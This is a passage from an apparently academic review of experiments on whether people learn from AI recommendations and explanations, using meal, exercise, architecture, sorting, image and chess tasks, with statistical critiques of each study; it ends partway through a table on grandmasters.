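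This benchmark doesn't measure learning, even though it often involves an unaided test. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone, the AI is right 80% of the time, and together they are right 78% of the time. The team fails the benchmark because it is less accurate than the AI alone. If working with the AI also raised people's unaided accuracy to 70%, the comparison would not change, because the researcher measured the 60% beforehand or in a different group. To detect the improvement, she would have to test people alone after they had worked with the AI.

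What studies measure also depends on the kind of explanation they show. In Rong and colleagues' survey, the most common type describes how features of a case affected the model's prediction. Researchers who show people such explanations will naturally want to know whether people understand the model better. They may also expect people to learn little about the task, since, according to Chen and colleagues' theoretical work, these explanations cannot improve a person's grasp of the correct answers unless the person brings relevant intuitions.

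According to Lai and colleagues, many studies rest on the hypothesis that explanations also help people "gain additional information or knowledge about the decision task at hand". None of the measures in their tables tests this directly. The focus on model explanations can explain why many studies test whether people understand the model, but not why this hypothesis went untested. Rong and colleagues suggest that explainable AI could borrow from pedagogy, with the AI as teacher and the user as student, but in their proposal the user learns about the model.

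Lai and colleagues found that most studies use what they call discovery tasks, in which the AI may detect patterns that people miss. Examples include predicting whether a defendant will reoffend and spotting fake hotel reviews. Unaided people do little better than chance at detecting deception, so they have plenty of room to improve. They have little to learn from emulation tasks, such as recognising a horse in a photograph, which people already do well and the AI merely imitates. Since most studies use discovery tasks, a lack of things to learn doesn't seem to explain why so few measure learning.

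Participants may still be unable to improve in 30 trials. The patterns may be counterintuitive, people may find it hard to tell real ones from accidents of the data, and most of these experiments don't give them the right answers. A researcher might reasonably expect no learning under these conditions, but the problem is how the experiments present the tasks, which may still be learnable. Lai and colleagues also found that researchers often choose tasks based on which datasets are available, so suitability for learning probably played little part.

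Short studies with paid online workers are common. In Berger and colleagues' data, 332 of 370 results came from studies with a single session, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or crowd workers. A single session rules out a test of retention, but it still allows an immediate unaided test, such as the one Contractor and Reyes gave students right after their study period. The choice of participants may discourage such a test, though this is only a plausible conjecture. A crowd worker who will never assess another defendant has little reason to learn how, and the researcher may see little reason to check whether she did.

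The cost of additional phases is probably another reason studies rarely measure learning, though there is little direct evidence for this. Rong and colleagues note that studies with people cost more than automated evaluations, which helps explain why so many papers have no participants, but they do not show that cost leads researchers to leave out unaided tests. Adding a pre-test and a post-test of 10 cases each to a study with 30 trials would increase the number of decisions per person by two-thirds. For a study with about 309 participants, the average in Raees and Papangelis's review, that would mean some 6,200 more decisions.

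A researcher also needs new test cases of similar difficulty and a group that practises without the AI. If people learn only slightly in a short session, she may need many more participants to detect it. Bringing people back later is even more expensive. Contractor and Reyes paid ten times as much for two sessions as for one. Cost is a good explanation for the lack of delayed tests, but a less convincing one for the lack of 10 unaided questions at the end of a session that people are already attending.

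### When assisted accuracy is the right outcome

Lai and colleagues advise researchers to choose measures that fit their question, and assisted accuracy fits many questions well. A patient wants a correct diagnosis, and gains nothing extra today if the doctor could also have reached it without the software. If the AI will always be available, an employer may sensibly choose the system that leads to the best assisted decisions. Where people barely beat chance on their own, teaching them a task the machine already does well may even waste their time.

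A numerical example shows how strong this argument can be. Imagine an advice tool that lets people decide correctly 90% of the time while they use it, but leaves them at 60% without it. A teaching tool gives 85% with the AI and 70% without. If the AI is available for a fraction p of all decisions, the average accuracies are:

- Advice tool: 90p + 60(1 − p)
- Teaching tool: 85p + 70(1 − p)

The two tools give equal average accuracy when p is two-thirds, and the advice tool is better above that. If the AI is unavailable only 1% of the time, people average 89.7% with the advice tool and about 84.9% with the teaching tool. Occasional outages alone are therefore a weak reason to give up assisted accuracy.

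Trust is a legitimate aim, too, since an accurate system is no use to someone who ignores it. Visser and colleagues cite evidence from the 1990s that people used the automated systems they trusted and avoided those they did not. But they argue that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, and that people should distrust an AI's mistaken predictions while still using its good ones, rather than trust it as much as possible. To test whether an explanation achieves this, researchers have to study people while they have the AI's advice.

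Oversight may also require knowledge of the model rather than the task. Fifteen papers in Rong and colleagues' survey examined whether explanations help people notice undesired model behaviour, such as unfair decisions, bias or failures. An auditor of a bail algorithm, for example, needs to find out whether it treats defendants unfairly. She does not need to predict reoffending better than the algorithm does, so a test of her unaided predictions would not measure how well she audits.

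These arguments depend on how people will use the AI, and several common situations weaken them. The example of the two tools treats all decisions as equally important. If a hospital loses its system during an emergency, a few hours of unaided work may matter far more than their share of the year suggests. People also change jobs, and organisations stop paying for software, so p can fall to zero for someone who had good reason to expect to keep the AI.

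Assisted accuracy already includes the mistakes the AI made during the experiment, but a problem arises when the AI later makes more mistakes, or different ones. Lai and colleagues warn that a model's accuracy in use can differ from its measured accuracy, especially when the new cases differ from those it was trained on.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between two meals with help from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Ben copies every answer and scores 90%. Ana corrects half of the AI's errors but wrongly overrules it on 5% of the cases where it is right, so she scores 0.95 × 90 + 0.5 × 10, or 90.5%. An experiment would need a very large number of trials to tell their scores apart. If the AI's accuracy then falls to 70% and both continue as before, Ben drops to 70% while Ana scores 81.5%. The more accurate the AI is during the experiment, the less useful assisted accuracy is for predicting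 how well a person would cope with a worse one.

The experimenter could notice this difference by looking only at the cases where the AI was wrong, but she still would not know why Ana caught the errors. Ana might have noticed only that the AI fails on dark photographs, which would not help her once it began to fail on bright ones. If she knew which foods are high in fat, she would have a better chance of recognising an unfamiliar kind of error. An unaided test measures that knowledge more directly, but it does not show whether Ana will use it when the AI confidently gives a different answer. Researchers studying people who must check an AI's work therefore need both an unaided test and a record of how those people respond to wrong advice.

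The choice of measure also affects which tools get built. Lai and colleagues call evaluation measures value-laden because the measures a field adopts can shape what it produces. If researchers compare the two imaginary tools only by assisted accuracy, the advice tool scores 5 points higher, and its designers never learn that its users score 10 points lower than the other tool's users once the AI is removed.

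## Experiments that remove the AI after it has given recommendations and explanations

Much of the research on whether people learn from explained recommendations goes back to the meal experiments that Gajos and Mamykina published in 2022. They predicted that people given a recommendation with an explanation would make better decisions but not learn, because they could ignore the explanation once they had the answer. An earlier project had found that people playing chess learned from an AI's recommendations and explanations, but Gajos and Mamykina were unsure how far that result would generalise, since chess players tend to think hard already.

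### Three ways of showing the same advice

Participants answered three questions on each food fact, first a pre-test, then a question with some kind of help, and finally a post-test. The program shuffled the questions, so questions on other facts could come between an explanation and its post-test. Half of the participants finished all 24 questions within about six minutes.

Every participant received three kinds of help, each on a random selection of the facts. Two kinds involved no AI and were the same in every experiment. With minimal feedback, participants saw whether their answer was right, and with explanation feedback, they also saw the reason.

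The third kind of help was a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, which was always right. In the first experiment, it gave a recommendation and an explanation together. In the second, people answered on their own, then saw both and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation, for instance that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and had to work out which meal it supported.

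The table gives the average normalized change from the pre-test.

| What the AI showed | Gain while the AI helped | Learning from the AI | Learning from minimal feedback | Learning from explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, after a first answer (268 people) | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation alone (221 people) | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

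All three designs improved decisions while the AI was helping. In the first experiment, recommendations with explanations produced a gain of 0.341, about twice the gain from either kind of feedback. On the post-test, however, people did about as well on facts the AI had explained with its recommendations as on facts for which they had received minimal feedback. They did significantly better on facts explained in feedback, although the explanations were identically worded.

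Gajos and Mamykina did not detect more learning from the recommendation and explanation than from minimal feedback. They conclude that people did not learn from the recommendation and explanation. However, they had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

In the second experiment, people learned far less from the AI (0.121) than from explanation feedback (0.354). This surprised Gajos and Mamykina because the two designs are similar: in both, people commit to an answer and then see the right one with a reason. With the AI, people's final answers were significantly better than their first ones, so they had certainly noticed the recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have accepted or rejected it without combining the explanation with what they already knew. People may also have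 read the explanation more carefully when it came as feedback on their performance than when it came as optional advice.

People learned significantly more from the AI than from minimal feedback only in the third experiment (p = 0.0007). In that experiment, they learned about as much from the AI as from explanation feedback, and their decisions had also improved while the AI was helping.

### Withholding the recommendation

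Gajos and Mamykina did not directly test whether the recommendation had prevented learning. They tested each AI design in a separate experiment with different participants, so people were not randomly assigned to see the explanation with or without a recommendation. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers who wanted to see their scores (217 of 251), while most in the third were paid online workers (185 of 221).

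The conclusion is more plausible because the two conditions without AI produced similar learning in all three experiments, between 0.32 and 0.35 for explanation feedback and between 0.14 and 0.19 for minimal feedback. If the participants in the third experiment had just been better learners, they should have learned more from the explanation feedback as well. Gajos and Mamykina also repeated the third experiment with volunteers only and found all the significant differences again. The paper gives the size of this replication as 270 people in the results but 300 in the introduction.

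A lack of feedback can't explain the difference either, because people who saw only the explanation learned even though they received no more feedback on their decisions than people in the other AI designs.

The screen layout could also account for this result. Green arrows pointed to the explanation when the AI gave only an explanation, but to the recommended answer in the other designs. Gajos and Mamykina acknowledge that the arrows may have drawn attention to the explanation. A fair comparison would keep the layout the same and randomize whether the recommendation appears.

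*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from a team that included Gajos, describes an experiment in which participants chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For each concept, such as whether an exercise suits a medical condition, the program randomly chose one of four options per block of questions: an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, the same help on request, or no help. Blocks without AI came before, between and after the assisted blocks, to measure what people had learned.

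The team used these data to train a program that chooses the kind of help for each question. The program's reward was (1 − λ)p + λd, where p is 1 if the current decision is right, d is 1 if the person later answers a related question correctly without help, and λ is the weight the designer gives to learning. The reward depends only on the current decision when λ is 0 and only on the later unaided answer when λ is 1.

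This experiment also shows that when an AI gives only explanations, people have no wrong answer to copy but can still draw the wrong conclusion from a true statement. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and its explanation then gave a true fact that favoured the worse option. For example, it might point out that running makes full use of someone's fitness when the person wants to become more flexible. The meal experiments could not measure this risk.

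Gajos and Mamykina split participants in the third experiment and its replication by need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When participants received only an explanation and had to work out the answer themselves, those who scored high on this measure learned more than those who scored low (0.388 against 0.255). Learning did not differ significantly between the two groups with either kind of feedback.

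### Explaining why a likely answer is wrong

Withholding the recommendation is a drastic solution, because many people use an AI to get one. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. They suspected that people learn little from ordinary explanations because they list the advantages of the AI's choice without addressing what the person would otherwise have chosen.

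Participants in the experiment picked the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One such person was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation would list everything that makes pilates suitable for her, including its intensity and that she can do it indoors with others. In the new explanation, participants first read that many people would choose resistance training. They then read that resistance training may build more muscle, but that pilates does much more for flexibility.

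To produce such a contrast, the system needs both the best answer and a likely wrong one. The researchers wrote a formula that scores how well an exercise fits a person's fitness, goals and preferences, gives each aspect a weight, and selects the exercise with the highest total. They estimated one set of weights from an exercise scientist's rankings and another from 100 choices by 20 laypeople. The system uses the first set to find the best exercise and the second to find the one laypeople are most likely to choose. If these are the same, it uses laypeople's next most likely choice as the wrong answer.

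The system then compares the two exercises aspect by aspect, using the expert's weights:

difference for an aspect = expert's weight × (fit of the recommended exercise − fit of the likely wrong answer)

In an invented example, pilates earns 1 point for muscle and 3 for flexibility, resistance training earns 2 and 0, and both earn 1 for being an indoor activity. The differences, pilates minus resistance training, are −1 for muscle, +3 for flexibility and 0 for being indoors. The explanation therefore includes muscle as a drawback of pilates, emphasizes flexibility as its advantage and omits the indoor setting. GPT-4, a language model, turned the result into prose and added facts the reader needs, such as that pilates stretches the muscles.

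Laypeople's choices are hard to predict. The weights estimated from their choices correctly predicted which of two exercises a person preferred in 69% of the choices left out of the estimation. The system also made the same prediction for everyone, so some participants read about a mistake they would not have made.

Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned people to five groups and analysed the results of 628. Everyone did 5 tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then another 5 alone. One group never had an AI, and another received recommendations with ordinary explanations. The other three received explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the predicted wrong answer, a random exercise, or the participant's own first answer. People in the last group answered before seeing any advice, and they got an ordinary explanation if they had already chosen the AI's exercise.

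The AI was right on 10 of the 14 tasks. On the other four, it recommended the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose. The table shows accuracy on the final five tasks, adjusted for the pre-test, and how often people followed the AI's wrong recommendations.

| Group | Unaided post-test | Effect against no AI, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Wrong recommendations followed |
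|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.57) | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 | 0.40 (0.13 to 0.67) | 0.54 |
| Contrast with the person's first answer | 0.43 | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.74) | 0.59 |
| Contrast with the predicted wrong answer | 0.47 | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.94) | 0.58 |

People whose explanations contrasted the recommendation with the predicted wrong answer later did significantly better on their own than people who had read ordinary explanations, by 8 percentage points, or 0.35 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.60). During the assisted phase the two groups were about equally accurate, at 56% and 58% respectively, compared with 31% for people with no AI. People can therefore learn even when a recommendation is on the screen.

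The extra learning did not come with less overreliance, as people in both groups followed 58% of the AI's wrong recommendations. On tasks where the AI was wrong, people with an AI chose the best exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without one. Buçinca and colleagues point out that wrong recommendations were usually contrasted with an even worse exercise, which made the bad advice look good. They also measured overreliance while people were still learning. The final tasks came without advice, so it is unknown whether these participants would have caught more of the AI's errors afterwards.

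People's ratings of their own competence did not correlate with how much they improved. Those whose explanations contrasted the AI's recommendation with their own first answer felt less competent than those who received ordinary explanations, though they did no worse on the final tasks.

### What the ordinary explanations may have taught

Buçinca and colleagues report that ordinary explanations did not significantly improve learning compared with no AI. This does not clearly confirm the first meal experiment, because the published interval for the difference, from 0.03 to 0.57, lies entirely above zero. The difference was not significant because the researchers corrected for making several comparisons, which the interval does not reflect. The correction holds each comparison to a stricter standard, since making more comparisons makes it more likely that at least one will look significant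 by chance.

A standard deviation in this experiment was about 23 percentage points, so the estimate is 7 points, with an interval from less than 1 point to about 13. The data are compatible with anything from almost no learning from ordinary explanations to nearly the 15 points estimated for the best contrasts. If anything, they suggest that people learned a little, and they don't support the claim that people learned nothing.

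The rules for excluding participants favor the AI groups, which makes the comparison with the no-AI group less certain. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people and removed anyone who was very fast or very slow. In the AI groups only, they also removed people who were right less than 20% of the time or who chose the same exercise in more than half of the study. Someone who copied every recommendation would be right on 71.4% of the assisted tasks and would probably stay in. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed would be right about one time in seven and would often be excluded, but someone who guessed in the no-AI group would stay in.

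The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that 87 people remained in the no-AI group, 138 in the group with ordinary explanations and 125 in the group with predicted contrasts. If each group started with 160 people, and everyone missing from the two AI groups would have guessed on the post-test, a rough calculation suggests that including them would lower the average from 39% to about 36% for ordinary explanations and from 47% to about 40% for predicted contrasts. Ordinary explanations would then be only about 4 points above the no-AI group's 32%, but predicted contrasts would still be about 8 points above it.

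That calculation leaves the no-AI group unchanged, although that group seems to have lost the most people. Its members had less to read, so the rule against fast answers may have removed more of them. If many of those removed were careless, the exclusions would make that group's results look better instead. Analyzing everyone who was randomly assigned would show which bias is larger. The comparison between ordinary explanations and contrasts is safer because the same rules applied to both groups.

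### Correct recommendations with wrong explanations

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, even the wrong recommendations came with true facts. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) studied the reverse, right recommendations with wrong explanations. People who merely copy the recommendation still answer correctly while the AI is present, but those who learn from the wrong explanation might do worse after the AI is removed.

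In one experiment, 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They were in four groups of 40. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's classification, one saw the classification with a correct explanation, and one saw it with an incorrect explanation. The AI's classifications were always correct. Everyone first read a description of the three styles, then classified 6 buildings alone, 12 with any AI help their group received, and 6 more alone. The photographs were new each time.

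The researchers used GPT-4o, another language model, to write the explanations. For the incorrect ones, they told it to mislead the reader using actual elements of the picture. For instance, it might justify the label Art Nouveau by pointing to features typical of Art Deco.

| Group | Accuracy during the main task | Accuracy on the unaided post-test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.83% | 51.25% |
| Classification only | 87.92% | 65.42% |
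| Correct explanation | 92.50% | 72.50% |
| Incorrect explanation | 86.04% | 63.33% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations impair people's later ability to do the task. They call this a misinformation effect, after psychological research in which misleading information distorted people's memory of an event. Their main evidence is the difference of about 9 points between the groups that received correct and incorrect explanations. Its p-value was .085 in a one-sided test after correction, which is significant only at a threshold of .10.

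A more serious problem is that the groups did not start out equal. The group with correct explanations already scored 6.7 points higher on the pre-test than the group with incorrect ones, and it improved by only 2.5 points more by the post-test. A pre-test gap of this size can easily arise by chance when each person classifies only six buildings, and the researchers found no significant differences on the pre-test. But the gap means that most of the apparent harm on the post-test was not an effect of the explanations.

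The difference in improvement between incorrect and correct explanations was far from significant (p = .97). But its interval runs from 17 points less improvement with incorrect explanations to 12 points more, so the experiment doesn't show that they were harmless. After the AI was removed, accuracy fell by about 23 points with incorrect explanations and by 20 with correct ones. Most of that drop came from losing an AI that was always right, so it doesn't show whether incorrect explanations impaired learning.

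The evidence is somewhat stronger for people's descriptions of the styles. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. The average score was 54.6% after incorrect explanations, 60.0% after correct ones and 62.4% after classifications alone. Only the difference between incorrect explanations and classifications alone was significant (p = .046). People who had no AI assistance averaged 57.2%, which was not significantly different from the group with incorrect explanations. Spitzer and colleagues caution that a language model may be a biased grader.

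More surprisingly, the group that saw no explanations improved by 16.7 points more than the group without AI, exactly as much as the group that received correct explanations. Its members had seen 12 correctly labeled buildings and could look up descriptions of the styles at any time, which amounts to a set of worked examples. People can therefore learn from recommendations alone if the task is to learn what belongs in a category. Being told "this building is Georgian" shows them what a Georgian building looks like, whereas they can't learn which ingredient contains fat from "choose the meal on the left".

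People who can learn from labels can also learn from wrong ones. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Vicente and colleagues of medical trainees who had worked with a systematically biased AI. The trainees reproduced the AI's bias in later decisions without it, but they were also slightly more accurate on the kind of case it had judged correctly. A post-test containing mostly that kind of case would have shown a benefit without detecting the bias.

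Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues raise a different problem with a 2026 study of diagnostic training by Cabitza and Vicente. Trainees' later accuracy without the AI depended on how it had supported them, particularly on whether they had received feedback on each case. Cabitza and Vicente interpret this as a transfer of knowledge. But the trainees may instead have become more likely to give a particular diagnosis, which raises accuracy on cases where that diagnosis is right even if they are no better at telling cases apart.

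Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used it to compare several designs, including recommendations with and without explanations and evidence without a recommendation. Let H be the share of diseased cases that a person calls diseased, and F the share of healthy cases that she wrongly calls diseased. Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve:

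- Sensitivity, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), is the ability to tell the cases apart.
- The criterion, c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)], is the tendency to answer one way or the other.

Suppose a trainee starts with H = 69% and F = 31%, so d′ is about 1 and c is 0. After working with an AI, she has H = 84% and F = 50%, so d′ is still about 1 but c has fallen to −0.5. Her accuracy on a test containing only diseased patients would have risen by 15 points, though she has only learned to say "diseased" more often. The meal questions are less vulnerable to this problem, because a habit of choosing the left-hand meal would not help a participant who sees the better meal equally often on each side.

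### Skipped explanations or unhelpful ones

These experiments suggest two possible reasons why people often learn little from recommendations that come with explanations. One is that people stop reading once they have an answer, in which case a designer would withhold or delay the recommendation. The other is that the explanation, even if people read it, doesn't address what they don't understand, in which case the designer would rewrite it.

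The meal experiments favour the first account. Gajos and Mamykina wrote their explanations to include only the fact that made one meal the better choice. Some participants will already have known that fact, but the explanations evidently contained something worth learning, because people learned a good deal from them when there was no recommendation. They learned more when they had to use the explanations, as one would expect if the recommendation had let them skip the thinking.

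*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) provides more direct evidence about reading. It found that participants often did not read explanations in detail, although the researchers had designed their studies assuming that people would look at every explanation with equal care. The finding shows that people skip explanations, but not that they skip them because they have a recommendation, which is the point on which the two accounts differ.

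The first account does not by itself explain the second meal experiment, in which people had to think of an answer before they saw any advice and still did not learn. Perhaps they thought about their own answer and then glanced only at the recommendation. If so, making people think before they see advice isn't enough, and they also need a reason to think about the explanation.

The exercise experiment supports the second account, because people learned more from one explanation than from another even though both came with a recommendation. But unlike the ordinary explanations, the contrasts also left out everything the two exercises had in common and showed people a second option. A participant who reads that "many people" would choose resistance training may become curious about why those people are wrong. The contrast would then work by getting people to read, as the first account would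 predict.

The predicted and random contrasts had the same format, so comparing them avoids most of these differences. People learned more from the predicted ones (47% against 41%), but the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues think the difference might be larger in other tasks, because even a random exercise was often a reasonable choice for the person. The result is weak evidence that addressing a likely mistake helps people learn.

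Participants shown contrasts with their own first answers scored 43%, which was not significantly different from the scores with predicted contrasts or ordinary explanations. If addressing people's mistakes were all that mattered, this group should have done best, because the system did not need to guess what they would choose. One possible reason they didn't is that they received an ordinary explanation whenever they had agreed with the AI. That must have been fairly common, since unaided people choose the best exercise about 30% of the time. When they disagreed, the advice also came as criticism, and people in this group felt less connected to the AI and less free in their choices.

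Both accounts are probably right about some situations, though the architecture experiment suggests that neither applies when people can learn from the recommendations themselves. To find out how much each contributes, a researcher could show or hide the recommendation and independently vary whether the explanation is ordinary or contrasts the best answer with a likely mistake. If people learn little because they skip explanations, hiding the recommendation should increase learning with both kinds. If they learn little because ordinary explanations don't address what they don't know, they should learn more from the contrasting explanations even when the recommendation is hidden. Recording how long people read and later asking them to recall the explanation would show whether a better explanation works because more people read it or because readers learn more from it.

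## Experiments that use AI explanations to teach

Researchers can also get people to read explanations by making that the task. In a teaching protocol, people study cases with an AI's explanations, usually along with the correct answers, and researchers score them only on new cases without explanations. Answers copied during study don't count toward the score, so reliance cannot raise it.

People in these experiments usually know that they are supposed to learn. Someone choosing a meal in a hurry may ignore an explanation that a student would read carefully. A good result therefore shows that people can learn from the explanation, but not that they would learn from it incidentally while using the AI to make decisions.

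### Michie's criterion

In 1988, Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed a standard he called ultra-strong machine learning. To meet it, a program must teach people what it has learned well enough that they do the task substantially better than people who have studied only the data. If a program derives a rule from 50 examples, the right comparison group is people who study the same 50 examples without the rule.

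Stephen Muggleton's group at Imperial College London turned this standard into experiments with programs that learn logical rules. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, give the definitions the group uses. Let E be a set of examples and M a learning algorithm. C_h is people's average accuracy on new cases after a brief study of the examples. C_ex is their average accuracy after studying an explanation based on M(E), the rule that the algorithm found in those examples. The explanatory effect is the difference:

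explanatory effect = C_ex − C_h

If people average 80% after studying the explanation and 70% after studying the examples alone, the effect is 10 points. A negative effect means the explanation was harmful. C_h is defined as "unaided" comprehension, but both groups take the test without help and differ only in what they studied. The explanatory effect is therefore close to Trattner's Epistemic Transfer Effect, with the examples alone as the comparison.

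The group's first experiment found that machine-learned rules improved people's accuracy on a simple classification task. In a later experiment with a simple two-player game, explanations helped in some cases and did harm in others. The researchers proposed a "cognitive window" to account for this. They predicted that an explanation does harm if it makes learners search through more possible rules than their working memory can handle, and brings no benefit if applying the rule mentally takes as much effort as solving the problem without it.

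### Merging before sorting

Ai and colleagues then tested whether explanations of an easy task help people learn a harder one. Participants arranged fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. The easy task was merging, or combining two rows already in order. The hard task was sorting a jumbled row of 6 to 10 pieces, which one can do by merging short rows into longer ones.

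Half of the participants learned merging before sorting, and the other half learned sorting first. In each half, some received explanations of merging, in words and pictures, that showed which comparison to make and which piece to place next. The others saw empty boxes instead, but everyone found out which answer was correct. Nobody received explanations of sorting, and everyone finished with a sorting test.

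The analysis covers 79 of the 124 people recruited online, those who scored within one standard deviation of the average on an abstract reasoning test. They took this test before the teaching, so the explanations cannot have influenced who was excluded, but the restriction leaves only about 20 people in each of the four groups.

Explanations barely changed the merging scores. The researchers had predicted this because the explained rule was no easier to carry out than what people would do anyway, and they count the result as support for the cognitive window. But with groups this small, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that explanations had no effect.

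On the sorting test, people who had learned merging first did significantly better (p = .001), while explanations again had no significant effect. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 based on how close an answer was to the correct order. Judging from the published figures, people who learned merging first averaged about 0.75 with explanations and 0.83 without them, so there is no sign that explanations helped even in the better teaching order.

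Ai and colleagues attribute the advantage of learning merging first to the smaller number of possible procedures a learner has to consider. In their analysis, a sorting program needs three rules built from eight relations if it can reuse merging, and five rules built from six relations if it cannot. Their simplified comparison gives 8³ = 512 possibilities against 6⁵ = 7,776. A simpler explanation is that people who learned merging first practised sorting just before the final test, whereas the others had a block of merging in between. The researchers acknowledge that such effects of position are hard to rule out.

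The researchers based their claim that explanations helped on how people sorted. They matched each participant's comparisons to known sorting procedures and looked for the procedure whose use had grown most since training.

| Group | Procedure | Users in training | Users in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | Quick sort | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Merging first, no explanations | Merge sort | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
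| Sorting first, with explanations | Dictionary sort | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sorting first, no explanations | Insertion sort | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

Quick sort is an efficient procedure that splits a row into lighter and heavier pieces. In the group that used it more, answers produced with quick sort scored higher than other answers (0.83 against 0.73). Ai and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people adopt an efficient strategy that worked better. However, people also changed strategy without explanations, and the increase in dictionary sort was the only increase that was not significant.

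The counts also exaggerate the changes. A participant counted as a user of a procedure after using it once, and the test had eight questions while the training had four. Someone with a one-in-eight chance of using quick sort on each question would have a 41% chance of counting as a user in training and a 66% chance in the test.

### Showing people where to look

For images, an explanation can mark the part that matters. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught online workers to recognise five species of butterfly, three conditions of the retina or three handwritten Chinese characters. Learners guessed the category of each of 20 images and then saw the correct label. Some groups also saw a heat map of the regions that had led an image classifier to that label. All learners then categorised 20 new images without feedback.

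The researchers also varied how they chose the teaching images. Some learners saw random ones, and others saw a sequence selected by an algorithm that predicts which images will correct the most mistakes. The table gives average accuracy on the test, with about 40 people per group.

| Teaching material | Butterflies | Retinas | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, labels only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
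| Random images, labels and heat maps | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Selected images, labels only | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| Selected images, labels and heat maps | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

The first two rows make the cleanest comparison because the researchers chose the images at random in both. Heat maps added about 12 points each for retinas and characters, but only 2 for butterflies. That 2-point gain is smaller than the error expected from giving 40 people 20 questions each, even if everyone were equally able.

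According to Chen and colleagues' theory, such heat maps alone cannot teach the task to people without relevant intuitions. But learners in this experiment also saw the correct labels and could compare the marked regions across 20 images. If the same dark band is marked on several butterflies of one species, learners get a good idea of what to look for.

A year later, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, marked two images at once. Their method takes pictures of two bird species and divides the classifier's representation of each into a 7 × 7 grid. It tries copying each cell of the second grid over each cell of the first, 2,401 combinations in all, and picks the one that most increases the classifier's probability for the second species. If the chosen cells show the birds' beaks, the learner sees that the beak distinguishes the two species.

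Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning took part in short sessions, each about a different pair of bird species, with nine training images and five test images. When they chose the wrong species in training, one version of the program told them only that they were wrong. Average test accuracy with this version was 71.09%. It was 74.29% with a second version, which also marked the region that mattered most to the classifier, and 78.77% with a third, which marked the regions in both birds.

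The statistical support for these differences is weak. Researchers usually require 95% confidence, but marking both birds was better than no explanation at 87% confidence and better than marking one bird at only 51%. Goyal and colleagues call for further study of the second comparison. The uncertainty may be partly because people saw few explanations. A student who got seven of the nine training images right saw only two explanations. In a small follow-up, nine people who knew nothing about machine learning scored 72.4% with the paired explanations and 61.7% without any. This difference is in the same direction, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

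### Chess moves and their reasons

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested whether the reasons for a chess program's moves could improve the play of non-experts. Participants played nine endgames a day for three consecutive days against Stockfish, a strong chess program. They had help only in the middle three games each day, and the researchers scored them on the other six.

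One group practised without guidance, a second saw the best move highlighted, and a third saw the highlighted move with a written reason. The reasons were based on the factors that Stockfish uses to evaluate a position, such as how many moves a player has available. The researchers also included whether a move captures a piece, gives check or leads to checkmate, which those factors leave out.

Das and Chernova used two measures. One was win percentage, which counted each draw or unfinished game as half a win. The other scored each move by its rank among the legal moves, so the third-best of 30 would score 100 × 27/29, or about 93.

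Only players who received the added facts did significantly better than those who practised without guidance. They also won more than players who saw only highlighted moves, but the quality of their moves was not significantly better. Players given reasons based only on Stockfish's factors did not do significantly better than the unguided players or those who saw only highlighted moves. They also did not differ significantly from players who got the added facts, so it is unclear how much those facts mattered. If they did matter, some of the benefit came from people's decision to tell beginners about checkmate, rather than from the AI.

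The analysis covers 60 players, about 15 per group, after Das and Chernova removed eight who missed a session or won every game. Because winning was the outcome, removing players who won every game could hide some of the benefit if good teaching produced more perfect records. The players' own impressions were also unreliable. On the first day, those who received the added facts felt that they had improved more than the unguided players, although their results that day did not differ.

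In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four chess grandmasters something that no human player knew. They searched for patterns inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They kept patterns that contained information absent from human games and that helped another AI choose AlphaZero's moves. For each pattern, they collected positions in which it was important.

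The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each of three or four patterns. Next, they saw the same puzzles with the sequences of moves AlphaZero had calculated, but no verbal explanation. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same patterns. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
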